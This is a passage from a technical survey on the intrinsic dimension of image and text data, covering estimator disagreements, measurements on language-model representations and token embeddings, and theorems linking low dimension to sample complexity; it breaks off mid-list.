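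Estimators do better when the dimension is small. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in lighting and in two coordinates of camera position, so the dimension should be 3. Six of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 5.9. The other two, which rely on principal component analysis, were 10 and 26.

On real photographs, the choice of estimator matters more than the choice of k. Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 as 7, 11, 21 and 96 using four methods. They preferred the Levina–Bickel method, which gave 21, because the others did badly on the ten-dimensional basenji pictures. They also thought some of the rankings looked wrong, such as TwoNN putting MNIST above CIFAR-100. The first reason is a good one, but the second weakens any later claim that harder datasets have higher dimension, since that expectation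 helped to choose the estimator.

### Dimension and the number of examples

Pope and colleagues also used BigGAN pictures in a controlled test of whether dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of basenjis and beagles, at 32 by 32 pixels, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free random numbers. They then trained a standard image-recognition network to tell the breeds apart until it classified every training picture correctly, and measured its error on 1,700 new pictures. With more free numbers, the network needed more training examples to reach a given error. This result does not depend on an estimate of the pictures' dimension, because the experimenters set its upper limit themselves.

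Next they kept all 128 numbers free and changed the size of the pictures, from 16 by 16 pixels up to 256 by 256. This multiplied the ambient dimension by 256 but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed. Enlarging a picture this way only copies pixels, so the experiment shows that redundant values barely make learning harder. A better camera is different because the finer detail it records may add new directions of variation.

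Real datasets followed the pattern loosely. The researchers took pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, converted every picture to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, and repeated the training. Datasets with higher estimates mostly needed more examples, but some curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimates would suggest. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is "not the only feature of data that influences sample complexity". CIFAR-100 is a clear exception in their own accuracy figures. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, yet the best classifiers of the time scored 93.5% on it and 99.4% on CIFAR-10, presumably because telling a hundred classes apart is harder than telling ten.

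Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, looked for one of the missing features by comparing four natural-image datasets with seven from radiology, including brain scans and chest X-rays. They trained six networks on yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a breast scan shows cancer, with 500 to 1,750 examples. In both groups, test loss generally rose with estimated dimension. But the rise was steeper for the medical images, and at a similar dimension and training-set size, networks trained on medical images did much worse.

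Konz and Mazurowski's explanation is a quantity they call label sharpness. For a pair of pictures with different labels, it is one divided by the distance between them, and a dataset's label sharpness is the largest value among sampled pairs. It is high when two nearly identical pictures have different labels. A small tumour changes the correct label but few of the pixels, whereas pictures of a cat and a truck differ across the whole image. The typical value was about 2.5 × 10^−4 for the medical datasets and 1 × 10^−4 for the natural ones. In the formula they test, the loss is proportional to label sharpness times n^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension and n is the number of examples.

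This can account for part of the gap. Sharper labels multiply the predicted loss by the same factor, about 2.5, at every dimension. That would make the medical networks worse, but on Konz and Mazurowski's logarithmic plot it would shift the curve up without making it steeper. They acknowledge that other factors could be involved. The comparison does show that two image datasets with the same dimension and the same number of examples can differ greatly in difficulty.

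### Differences between classes

All of these figures give one dimension to a whole dataset. Brown, Caterini and colleagues argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) that this hides the real structure. A handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8, and it may be impossible to change a 2 gradually into an 8 without passing through images that aren't proper digits. Each class may therefore lie on its own manifold, with its own dimension.

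To test whether the data lie in separate pieces, Brown and colleagues used a common type of image generator that feeds random numbers through a continuous function. Such a function cannot turn one connected cloud of numbers into several disconnected pieces. If the data are in pieces, training one generator per class should therefore give better pictures than training a single generator on everything with the same total computation. It clearly did on three of five datasets. On MNIST, for example, the usual error score for generated pictures fell from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the same data at random instead raised the score to 23.7, so having several generators was not enough. On SVHN the results were too noisy to tell, and on CIFAR-100 the single generator did much better, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 pictures per class.

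Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation, though they allow that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap. Another explanation is that pictures of one class are easier to model than a mixture of classes, whether or not a gap separates the classes.

The evidence that dimension differs between classes is stronger. The team ran the Levina–Bickel estimator on each class separately and found a wide range of values in every dataset except SVHN. They repeated the estimates on random subsets of each class, usually 1,000 pictures. Except on SVHN, the results varied much less between subsets than between classes, so chance does not explain the differences. Classes with higher estimates were also slightly harder to recognize. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between a class's dimension and a network's accuracy on it was about −0.25, so dimension accounts for roughly 6% of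 the variation in accuracy.

In one of their experiments, they generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, each from 120 random numbers, which gave an estimate of 22, and another 64,000, each from a single random number, which gave 3. The estimate for the two sets together was 5. This is about what averaging inverses would give, since 2/(1/22 + 1/3) is 5.3. A dataset with a few very simple kinds of picture can thus have a low overall estimate even if most of its pictures are complicated.

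The measured dimension also depends on how the images were collected. *3L-D* (2026) measured a new dataset of low-light video and found a lower dimension than the usual image datasets have. The researchers expected this because successive frames of a video closely resemble each other.

### Re-measurements in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues re-measured several classes with methods that calibrate the estimate against artificial data of known dimension. Four variants of the calibration gave estimates of 21 to 45 for ImageNet's koalas and 22 to 59 for a class of butterflies. Uneven contrast causes part of the disagreement. Pictures with little contrast lie close to the average picture, so they are nearest neighbours of many others and distort the distances and angles that the methods use. In a test on artificial data with 70 dimensions and similarly uneven amplitudes, one variant gave an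 estimate of 22.8, which rose to 71.9 after the researchers removed the differences in amplitude.

They then gave every koala picture the same average brightness and contrast, and the estimates from two of the variants rose, one from 25 to 72 and the other from 45 to 70. The rescaling cannot have raised the true dimension, because it is a Lipschitz function as long as the pictures are not nearly blank, and Schulte and Rügamer proved that Lipschitz functions never raise dimension. If 70 is about right for the rescaled pictures, the raw ones must have at least that many dimensions, and the estimates of 21 to 45 for them were too low.

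Estimates from diffusion models are much higher. Stanczuk and colleagues used the normal-bundle method, which counts the directions that lead off the manifold. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that they found 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The higher figure is about ten times the neighbour-based estimate for MNIST. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tried eight estimators on the digit 1; seven gave between 8 and 15, and the other gave 85.

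The older figures are probably too low, and some researchers take the higher ones as proof that they were severe underestimates. But the normal-bundle method can also be far off. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested it on artificial data of 900 dimensions in a space of 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Its average error was 2,171, so it counted practically all of the 3,072 directions as part of the data. Two neighbour-based methods erred in the other direction, with estimates below 80. In spaces of 784 values, the size of an MNIST picture, the normal-bundle method's average error ranged from 1 to 21 on sets with only one to three dimensions. The estimates of 66 and 152 for MNIST may therefore be too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

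Osada's own method separates the two kinds of direction more sharply, and its estimates were off from the 900 dimensions by only 12 to 19. Osada used it to compare generated pictures at a higher resolution, 512 by 512 pixels, based on the roughly 16,000 numbers that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to encode each one. Pictures with plain backgrounds and smooth colour gradients had the lowest dimensions, and cluttered or finely textured ones had the highest. Osada ranks the pictures but doesn't give a typical dimension, so there is still no reliable figure for high-resolution photographs.

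### Dimension at the scale of pixels

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025), Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli estimated the probability of individual pictures. They trained a neural network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 4,096 values each. To check that it had learned the distribution and not just memorized examples, they trained two copies on separate halves of the data. With 100,000 pictures each, the copies gave almost the same probability to any given picture.

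The most likely picture in the test set is about 10^14,000 times as probable as the least likely one. The likely pictures have small objects on blank backgrounds, and the unlikely ones are mostly dense texture. Unlikely pictures still appear in the dataset because there are so many more possible pictures of that kind.

From the same model, they calculated a local dimension around each picture, using the same principle as the denoising estimator of Yeats and colleagues. This dimension depends on both the picture and the amount of noise. It is low around a picture of a small object on a blank background, even when the noise is weak, and almost the full 4,096 around a picture of a dense texture, even when the noise is fairly strong. Almost every dimension between these extremes occurs somewhere in the dataset, over a range of noise levels with standard deviations up to a tenth of the full brightness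 scale.

The measurements at the weakest noise are less reliable. Pixel values are rounded to 256 steps, so measurements using noise much smaller than a step reflect the rounding rather than the scene. Rounding does not explain the nearly full dimension found at fairly strong noise.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli conclude that the dimensions they found "remain too high to explain how the curse of dimensionality may be lifted". Their network still learned from 100,000 images, so they infer that images must have some further regularity. One candidate is that distant parts of an image are nearly independent of each other.

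These results and an ImageNet dimension of about 45 can both be right, because the two measurements concern different distances. A photograph's nearest neighbours in a dataset usually show different scenes, and their distance from it depends mostly on the broad layout of light and dark. Konz and Mazurowski found that their estimates did not change with image resolution, which fits this explanation. The denoising measurement concerns small changes to a single picture, where every blade of grass can vary separately.

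The amount of information in a picture leads to the same conclusion. According to the density model, a typical picture takes about 4.2 bits per pixel, or 17,000 bits in all. Specifying a position along 45 directions to within one brightness step takes only a few hundred bits. A 45-dimensional set could account for the rest only if it were extremely large and tangled, and nobody has evidence of that.

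For distances between whole pictures, there is good evidence that images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. In the noise experiment, the estimate was at worst about twenty times too low, at k = 3 with 1,536 directions of noise. Even if the ImageNet estimate of 45 were that far off, the dimension would be around 900, compared with 150,528 recorded values. The evidence does not support one exact number, since estimates for the same koala pictures range from 21 to 72. Nor does it support one smooth manifold, because the dimension changes from class to class, from picture to picture and with the distance at which it is measured.

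## The measured dimension of text and of language-model representations

The estimated dimension of text depends on how the text is turned into vectors. A photograph is already a list of numbers, so the distance between two photographs can be computed without training a model. Text is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so someone has to choose a way to turn paragraphs into vectors before there is a distance between them. In 2010, Isidoros Doxas and colleagues represented paragraphs by the logarithms of their word counts. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) point out in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* that the raw counts would have given a very different dimension.

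Most recent studies take their vectors from language models. These models represent each input token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in many models with about seven billion parameters, and every layer updates the list. A researcher can choose as data points the vectors for the tokens of a single passage, for the last tokens of thousands of prompts, or for the entries in the model's vocabulary, and the measured dimension means something different in each case.

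### Passages as clouds of tokens

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, gave every passage its own dimension. They ran passages of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a model that encodes text rather than writing it, and treated the output vectors of each passage as a cloud of points. Their estimator, the persistent homology dimension, joins the points with the shortest possible network of links. For n points from a d-dimensional set, the total length of the links grows as

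n^(1 − 1/d).

On a curve (d = 1) the length stops growing, because new points only split existing links, while on a surface (d = 2) it grows as √n. The researchers drew random subsets of different sizes from each cloud, fitted the power of n at which the length grows, and solved for d.

The estimated intrinsic dimension of human-written English was 9.5 for Wikipedia articles, 9.2 for Reddit stories and 9.6 for Stack Exchange answers, with a spread of about 1 between passages. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave about 12 for the same texts. Most European languages were near 9, and Chinese and Japanese were near 7. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024), a study of machine-written Hindi, found 6 to 7 for human-written Hindi. Some of these differences may come from the encoder. Tulchinskii and colleagues used one multilingual model for all languages other than English, and in their English tests smaller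 encoders gave lower estimates.

Three hundred points are also very few. By the Eckmann–Ruelle rule, they can establish a dimension of at most about 5, so a value of 9 is an extrapolation. However, this estimator performed better than the other estimators on small, noisy artificial datasets.

Text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5 lower in dimension than human text, and this was the finding that attracted attention. The effect is small, since doubling the number of points multiplies the total length of the links by 1.85 at d = 9 and by 1.82 at d = 7.5. The scores of human and machine text also overlapped. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human passages, the method caught 40% of the GPT-3.5 passages.

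This gap did not hold for newer models. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) found that text from GPT-4o had a higher dimension than human text, while text from an older GPT-3.5 model still had a lower one. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) likewise describes the distinction as fading for newer models. Even in the original experiments, models that chose their words more randomly produced text with a higher dimension than human writing. The estimate probably reflects how varied a passage's wording is, and older models at ordinary settings wrote more uniformly than people do.

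### Next-word predictions along a book

Du and Tanaka-Ishii used a model's predictions as data points instead of its internal vectors. At each position in a book, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the whole list of probabilities is one point. The distance between two lists p and q is

2·arccos( Σ √(p(w)·q(w)) ),

summed over all words w. It is zero for identical predictions and π for predictions with no word in common. The correlation dimension is then the power with which the share of pairs closer than ε grows with ε.

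The measured dimension was 6.42 for an English translation of *Don Quixote*. Across 144 books, the averages were 6.4 for English, 6.8 for Chinese, 7.3 for Japanese and 5.8 for German. Japanese and Chinese rank highest here but ranked lowest in the passage measurements. GPT-2's training text was almost entirely English, so its figures for other languages are hard to interpret.

Several facts support the English result. Each estimate used up to 150,000 words, enough to establish a dimension of about 10 by the Eckmann–Ruelle rule. The share of pairs within a given distance followed a steady power of that distance as the share fell from a tenth to a hundred-millionth, though at this dimension the distances vary only about twelvefold. Models with about 124 million to 34 billion parameters gave the same average. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the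 measurement on articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and found that the estimates settle near 6.5 as models get better at predicting the text. Programs in Python, Java and C gave about 5.

That agreement is expected if the number is a property of the language, because all good models approximate the same next-word probabilities, whereas their internal vectors can differ freely. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured it on only part of the text, dropping every position where one word had a probability of 50% or more. With those positions included, the slope at short distances fell below 2. They argue that the confident predictions form a separate pattern from which we can learn little about how language unfolds, since random draws from a simple distribution produce it too. This is a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but it means that 6.5 is the dimension only of the places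 where the next word is uncertain.

They also describe 6.5 as a lower bound. The full state of a text at some point is the probability of every possible continuation, so two contexts can give the same probabilities for the next word but different probabilities for the words after it. Keeping only the next-word probabilities can bring states closer together but never push them apart, so it cannot raise the dimension, just as a Lipschitz layer cannot.

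### The last token, layer by layer

To compare whole prompts, researchers usually take the vector of the last token, because only that vector carries information about the whole prompt. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) did this for five models of about seven billion parameters in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They cut 20-token extracts from books, web text and Wikipedia, in batches of 10,000, and applied the Gride estimator at every layer, choosing a neighbour distance where the estimate was stable. Extracts of 128 tokens gave similar results in the two models they rechecked.

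The estimated intrinsic dimensions were on the order of 10, in a space of 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the estimates rose from about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen again by layer 20 of 32. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came at layers 17 to 23. A smaller peak usually followed near the final layer. When the researchers shuffled the words of the source texts, the estimates stayed low in every layer. Untrained models showed no peak.

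Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the place where a model finishes its first full analysis of the text. They trained small classifiers on the vectors of each layer. Sentence length became harder to recover as the estimated dimension rose, while the classifiers for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy within the peak. Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the average prediction error across fifteen pairs of model and text collection. The peak's height was only weakly related to performance.

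The true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the peak in measured dimension must have another cause. Schulte and Rügamer ruled out the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 at every layer. They found that the vectors grow longer from layer to layer, and suggest that the model moves each prompt's last token into its own region as it adds context. They prefer to describe the peak as variance spreading over more directions in the early layers and then concentrating again.

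Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used the vectors of each layer to predict fMRI recordings of people's brain activity as they took in language. Layers with higher estimated dimension predicted that activity better. This makes the estimate a useful index of what a layer does, but it does not show that the estimate counts the directions in which text varies.

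### Reasoning prompts

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports that reasoning in language models occupies manifolds of about 20 to 25 dimensions, regardless of subject or model size. Anderson gave two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, questions in mathematics, law, science and programming, and recorded the final-layer vectors as the models wrote out their reasoning steps.

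Anderson computed the dimension figure on the starting vectors, taken at the last token of each prompt before the model has written anything, not on those steps. It therefore measures how the questions in a set differ from one another, much as Cheng and colleagues' figures do, rather than the path of a chain of reasoning. The detailed results also give a wider range, 15 to 25. The estimator was Levina–Bickel with ten neighbours, and the programming set had only 164 problems, so each point's neighbours made up 6% of that set.

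Anderson also counted the straight directions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the same vectors, and got between 92 and 501. This count seems to depend heavily on the sample. It was 92 to 115 for the 164 programming problems and 235 to 237 for the 500 science questions. It was exactly 501 for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one, which suggests that the calculation stopped at 500 components without reaching 95%. If so, the paper's claim that the larger model "collapsed" legal reasoning from 501 directions to 274 starts from the wrong figure, and the unchanged figure for mathematics may only mean that both counts reached the 500-component limit.

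### The vocabulary and the manifold test

Before its first layer, a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed vector stored for each entry in the vocabulary. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these vectors could lie on a smooth manifold.

The test starts from one token and counts how many others lie within a distance r. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows as r^d while r stays below the reach, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line of slope d. A significant change of slope counts against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, which they call a fiber bundle, that allows the data to have thickness. A narrow strip, for example, has slope 2 at distances smaller than its width and slope 1 beyond it. In a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as r grows but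 cannot rise. A point on the stick of a lollipop, just below the sweet, breaks this rule because its surroundings look like a line close up and a solid ball further out.

They applied the test to every token in four models at a significance level of 0.001. I added the fourth column below, which shows how many rejections chance alone would produce if that level applied to each token separately.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Expected by chance | Median dimension, short distances | Median dimension, longer distances |
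|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four vocabularies is a manifold. Their test rejected the looser structure at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. They state that the p-values account for multiple testing, but the counts are so close to the chance column that the threshold appears to apply to each token separately, in which case most of the rejections may be false alarms. A few are not, because the smallest p-values, between 10^−7 and 10^−9, are far below what chance would give among 50,000 tokens. If the listed values are uncorrected, seven of the 195 rejections would remain significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the size of each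 vocabulary.

A single real failure refutes a smooth manifold, provided the test used only distances below the reach. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by looking at plots for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a very sharply curved manifold could produce the same changes of slope. The last two columns are stronger evidence against a simple description of the geometry. The median estimate for GPT-2 is 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones, and the middle half of its tokens ranges from 20 to 531 at short distances. Llemma's estimate of 4,096 equals its number of coordinates and probably reflects a cap in the calculation.

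They also infer that a model will respond less stably to prompts containing the irregular tokens, several of which, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning. They prove that under certain conditions the irregularities carry through to the output, but they did not measure any model's responses.

Schulte and Rügamer's argument that a language model's hidden states strictly have dimension zero is a more fundamental objection, and it also applies to the vocabulary, because the vocabulary is a finite set of points. A set of separate points is a manifold of dimension zero, so the embeddings satisfy the manifold hypothesis trivially. Robinson and colleagues make the question meaningful by treating the tokens as a sample from some continuous space. That is hard to justify for a vocabulary, because there are no more tokens to draw. It is easier to justify for prompts, because there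 are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens, and although most are gibberish, nobody will ever collect enough sensible ones for the gaps between them to show.

### What "text is low-dimensional" can mean

If the estimates measured one property of text, scrambling the words should move them all in the same direction. It does not:

| Study | Data point | Ordinary text | Scrambled or random text |
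|---|---|---|---|
| Tulchinskii and colleagues | Token vectors within a passage | About 9 | Higher |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | Next-word probabilities along a book | About 6.5 | 13 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of a 20-token extract | Of the order of 10, with a peak | Lower in the middle layers, with little or no peak |

Random words make the tokens of a passage more varied and the predictions more scattered. They also give the model little usable context, which is probably why the last-token vectors of scrambled extracts differ in fewer ways. The claim that text is low-dimensional is therefore true of particular vectors in particular models, over the distances that a few thousand samples can probe, and not of text itself.

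A low estimate also does not indicate that the text is easy to learn. Cheng and colleagues examined published copies of the Pythia model from different stages of training and found that the estimates increased at every layer as training went on. The untrained network, which could not predict anything, had the lowest dimension. The comparison with 4,096 coordinates is less impressive than the comparison with the pixels of a photograph, because the model's designers chose the number 4,096.

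The correlation dimension of 6.5 is the best candidate for a property of language itself, because good models agree on it. But it describes the outputs of the function that a language model learns, and simple outputs can depend on inputs in complicated ways. Whether a number is prime has only two possible answers, but the pattern of primes is hard to learn from examples.

The evidence is therefore weaker for text than for images. Image estimates come directly from the pixels, and Pope and colleagues used generated pictures to link dimension to the number of examples a network needs. None of the text studies includes a comparable experiment, in which researchers vary the number of free factors behind a collection of texts and count how many examples a model needs.

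## What low intrinsic dimension does and does not do for a learner

In the experiments of Pope and colleagues, a network needed more examples when the pictures varied in more directions, and extra pixels made little difference. There are theorems that fit this pattern. Stone's minimax rate for the squared error, n^(−2s/(2s+D)), has the ambient dimension in its exponent. If the inputs lie on a set of intrinsic dimension d, several methods achieve

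n^(−2s/(2s+d))

up to logarithmic factors, without anyone telling them where the set is. For ImageNet, this replaces 150,528 with about 45, which looks like a complete answer to the curse of dimensionality. The numbers that come out of the formula show that it is only a partial one.

### How nearest neighbours adapt to the data

The simplest method with this property is k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the output at a new input x by averaging the outputs of the k closest training examples. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that its squared error can fall as n^(−2/(2+d)). The proof assumes that the target function is Lipschitz (the case s = 1) and that the noise in the outputs has limited variance and few extreme values. It also assumes that multiplying the radius of a ball around x by ε < 1 leaves at least about ε^d of the ball's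 probability. This condition uses the idea behind pointwise dimension, but over a range of radii instead of in the limit as the radius goes to zero.

Suppose the whole dataset fits in a ball of radius 1 around x. A ball of radius r around x then contains about r^d of the probability, and so about n·r^d examples. This number equals k when r = (k/n)^(1/d), so that is roughly the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. For a fixed k, this distance shrinks as n^(−1/d), regardless of the ambient dimension.

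The true outputs of the k neighbours differ from the output at x by at most L·r, which contributes a squared error of at most L²·(k/n)^(2/d). Averaging reduces the noise error to about σ²/k, where σ² is the noise variance. A larger k reduces the noise error further but includes neighbours further from x. The two errors balance when k is about n^(2/(2+d)), and each is then about n^(−2/(2+d)). This is the cell calculation behind Stone's rate, with d in place of D.

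With 10,000 examples and d = 2, the balance is at k = 100, and all 100 neighbours lie within about 0.1 of x. With d = 43, the balance is at one or two neighbours, which are about 0.8 away.

The best k depends on d, which the learner does not know. Kpotufe increases k at each point until the squared distance to the k-th neighbour exceeds an estimate of the noise error, which falls as 1/k. At every point, this rule nearly achieves the best rate for the dimension near that point, so it works for data made of pieces with different dimensions. Kpotufe also proved that no method can improve on the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) for every Lipschitz function if the data have dimension d everywhere.

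The ambient dimension D can still matter through a theorem's conditions. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a convergence rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension d for manifolds of limited volume and curvature, but only if k is at least 256·D·log n, and larger for high confidence. For ImageNet, 256·D alone is 38 million, and k cannot exceed the 1.2 million labelled images in the standard dataset. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this dataset, although nearest neighbours may work with a far smaller k than the proof requires.

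### Deep networks and diffusion models

Deep networks can achieve the rate for any smoothness s. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a bounded manifold with positive reach by constructing such a network. The proof covers the manifold with balls whose radius is less than half its reach, so that each piece is nearly flat and can be described by d coordinates. One part of the network determines which pieces contain the input, another evaluates a polynomial that approximates the target function on each piece, and a third combines the results. The number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows as ε^(−d/s), apart from logarithms and a small term that depends on D.

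*Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) reached the same rate by a similar route for manifolds with very smooth coordinates. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) did not require the set to be smooth. It used the box-counting dimension, so its theorem covers fractals such as the Koch curve, a jagged line of dimension 1.26. It also proved that no method can beat the rate across all such sets.

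These theorems describe the network that minimizes the training loss over a chosen class of networks, but give no method for finding it. Schmidt-Hieber calls computing it "extremely hard if not infeasible". Someone must also choose the class, and *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) points out that this requires knowing d when the construction uses local coordinates, whereas nearest-neighbour methods can be used without knowing d or whether the data form a manifold.

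The constants can be enormous too. Nakada and Imaizumi's limit on the number of parameters contains the factor D^d, which is about 10^20 for images with D = 784 pixels and intrinsic dimension d = 7. A much smaller network might perform as well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Diffusion models learn a whole distribution of data instead of a function. The usual measure of their error is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn the model's distribution into the true one. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, proved that this error can fall as

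n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d))

up to logarithmic factors, where s is now the smoothness of the data's density on the manifold. They assume a smooth manifold with a minimum reach and a density that is never close to zero or very large.

An earlier theorem had the same power of n but multiplied the error by D^(s+d/2). If the images have at least as many pixels as there are examples, that bound grows as data are added, so it cannot explain why diffusion models work. The new bound depends on D only through its logarithm. Azangulov and colleagues achieved this by showing that, at a noisy point, the direction the model has to learn depends almost entirely on the part of the manifold near the original, clean point. Like the theorems on networks, theirs assumes that training finds the best network in the class.

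### What the exponent still costs

The papers often stress the contrast between d and D. Chen and colleagues illustrate the curse of dimensionality with ImageNet, where the number of images needed for a typical error of ε is of order ε^(−(2s+D)/s). For s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^150,530. Replacing D with 43, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet, gives 10^45, which is far smaller but still more images than anyone will ever collect.

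The amount of data needed to improve a model leads to the same conclusion. Halving the squared error requires 2^(1+d/2s) times as much data. With s = 1 and d = 43, this factor is 2^22.5, or about six million. A developer who started with ImageNet's 1.2 million images would need about seven trillion to halve the error once. At d = 7, the lowest estimate for handwritten digits, the factor is about 23. Under the diffusion-model rate, halving the Wasserstein error at d = 43 and s = 1 also takes about six million times as much data.

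| Intrinsic dimension (d) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 256 | 23 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 27 | 23,000 | 215 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 43 | 5.9 million | 3,400 | 39 | 4.2 |
| 900 | 6 × 10^135 | 10^68 | 2 × 10^27 | 12 million |

The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the squared error. The last row uses the dimension ImageNet would have if its estimate were as far off as the worst estimate in Pope and colleagues' noise experiment.

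Low dimension therefore weakens the premise that no one will ever have enough examples, but does not refute it. People can collect enough examples for a task like reading digits even if s = 1, but for photographs they can do so only if the target function is also very smooth. With d = 43 and a typical error of 0.1, the formula gives about 14,000 images if s = 20 and 10^45 if s = 1.

### Whether real tasks are that smooth

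Twenty bounded derivatives help only if the bounds are small. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional set of diameter 1 and the output can change completely over a distance of 0.1. There are then about 10^d regions in which the function can take unrelated values, and a learner needs examples from most of them before smoothness helps. At d = 43, that is about 10^43 examples, whatever s is. Kpotufe's lower bound shows the same for s = 1. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case error is at least of order L^(2d/(2+d))·n^(−2/(2+d)), so it stays large until n reaches about L^d. At d = 43, L^d is about nine trillion even when L = 2.

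For many real tasks, the function to be learned seems unlikely to be very smooth with small derivatives. The correct label of a picture jumps at the border between categories. If a gap without data separates the categories, as Brown and colleagues' results suggest for some image datasets, a smooth function can change inside the gap, but a narrow gap requires large derivatives. Konz and Mazurowski's medical images are a hard case because their label sharpness is high. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

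Nakada and Imaizumi's measurements give a rough idea of s for one task. They trained networks on 100 to 500 handwritten digits and found that the test error fell as n^(−0.20). If the worst-case formula described this task exactly, with their neighbour-based estimate of d = 13, s would be about 1.6, or 4.3 if the error they plotted is not squared. Both values are far below 20, but the slope is uncertain because the range of n is so small, and the formula describes only the worst case.

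### Low-dimensional data that are still hard

The rates in d also leave out the size and shape of the set on which the data lie. Narayanan and Mitter (2010), in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, studied a learner that must find a manifold close to the data. The number of examples that suffices does not depend on D and is at most polynomial in the curvature, but it is exponential in d and roughly proportional to the manifold's volume.

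They also proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Their hard case is a manifold made of many small, separate d-dimensional spheres, chosen at random from a much larger collection. An example reveals only the sphere it lies on, so a learner needs examples from most of the chosen spheres to find the manifold. The number of small spheres that fit into a given volume grows exponentially with d. This result is about finding the manifold, which a learner that only has to predict labels may not need to do.

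Pointwise dimension does not depend on volume, so a curve has dimension 1 however long it is. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, used this to build one-dimensional data on which learning is exponentially hard. Their curve winds through the D-dimensional unit cube and passes close to exponentially many of its corners. Near a corner, every coordinate is close to 0 or 1, so a random point on the curve looks much like a random string of bits. The target functions are parities, which depend on whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of the bits is odd or even. A small network with one hidden layer can compute them.

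Parities, which depend on whether a hidden subset of the input bits has an odd number of ones, are hard for any learner that uses only averages over the data, measured with limited precision. Gradient descent is essentially such a learner, since each step follows an average over examples. Changing one bit in the hidden subset flips the answer, so every wrong guess about the subset gives an average near zero and no information about how to improve. Kiani and colleagues proved that such a learner needs exponentially many queries. An algebraic method can find an exact parity from few examples, so they also proved a hardness result for all efficient algorithms, assuming that certain cryptographic functions are hard to learn.

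The curve in this construction bends only moderately. The theorem holds when the reach grows more slowly than √D, and the difficulty comes from the curve's exponential length. Kiani and colleagues identify two conditions on curvature that remove it, for a fixed intrinsic dimension:

- The reach grows faster than √D. Since √D is the length of the cube's longest diagonal, a set with such a reach is nearly flat, and its volume grows only polynomially with D.
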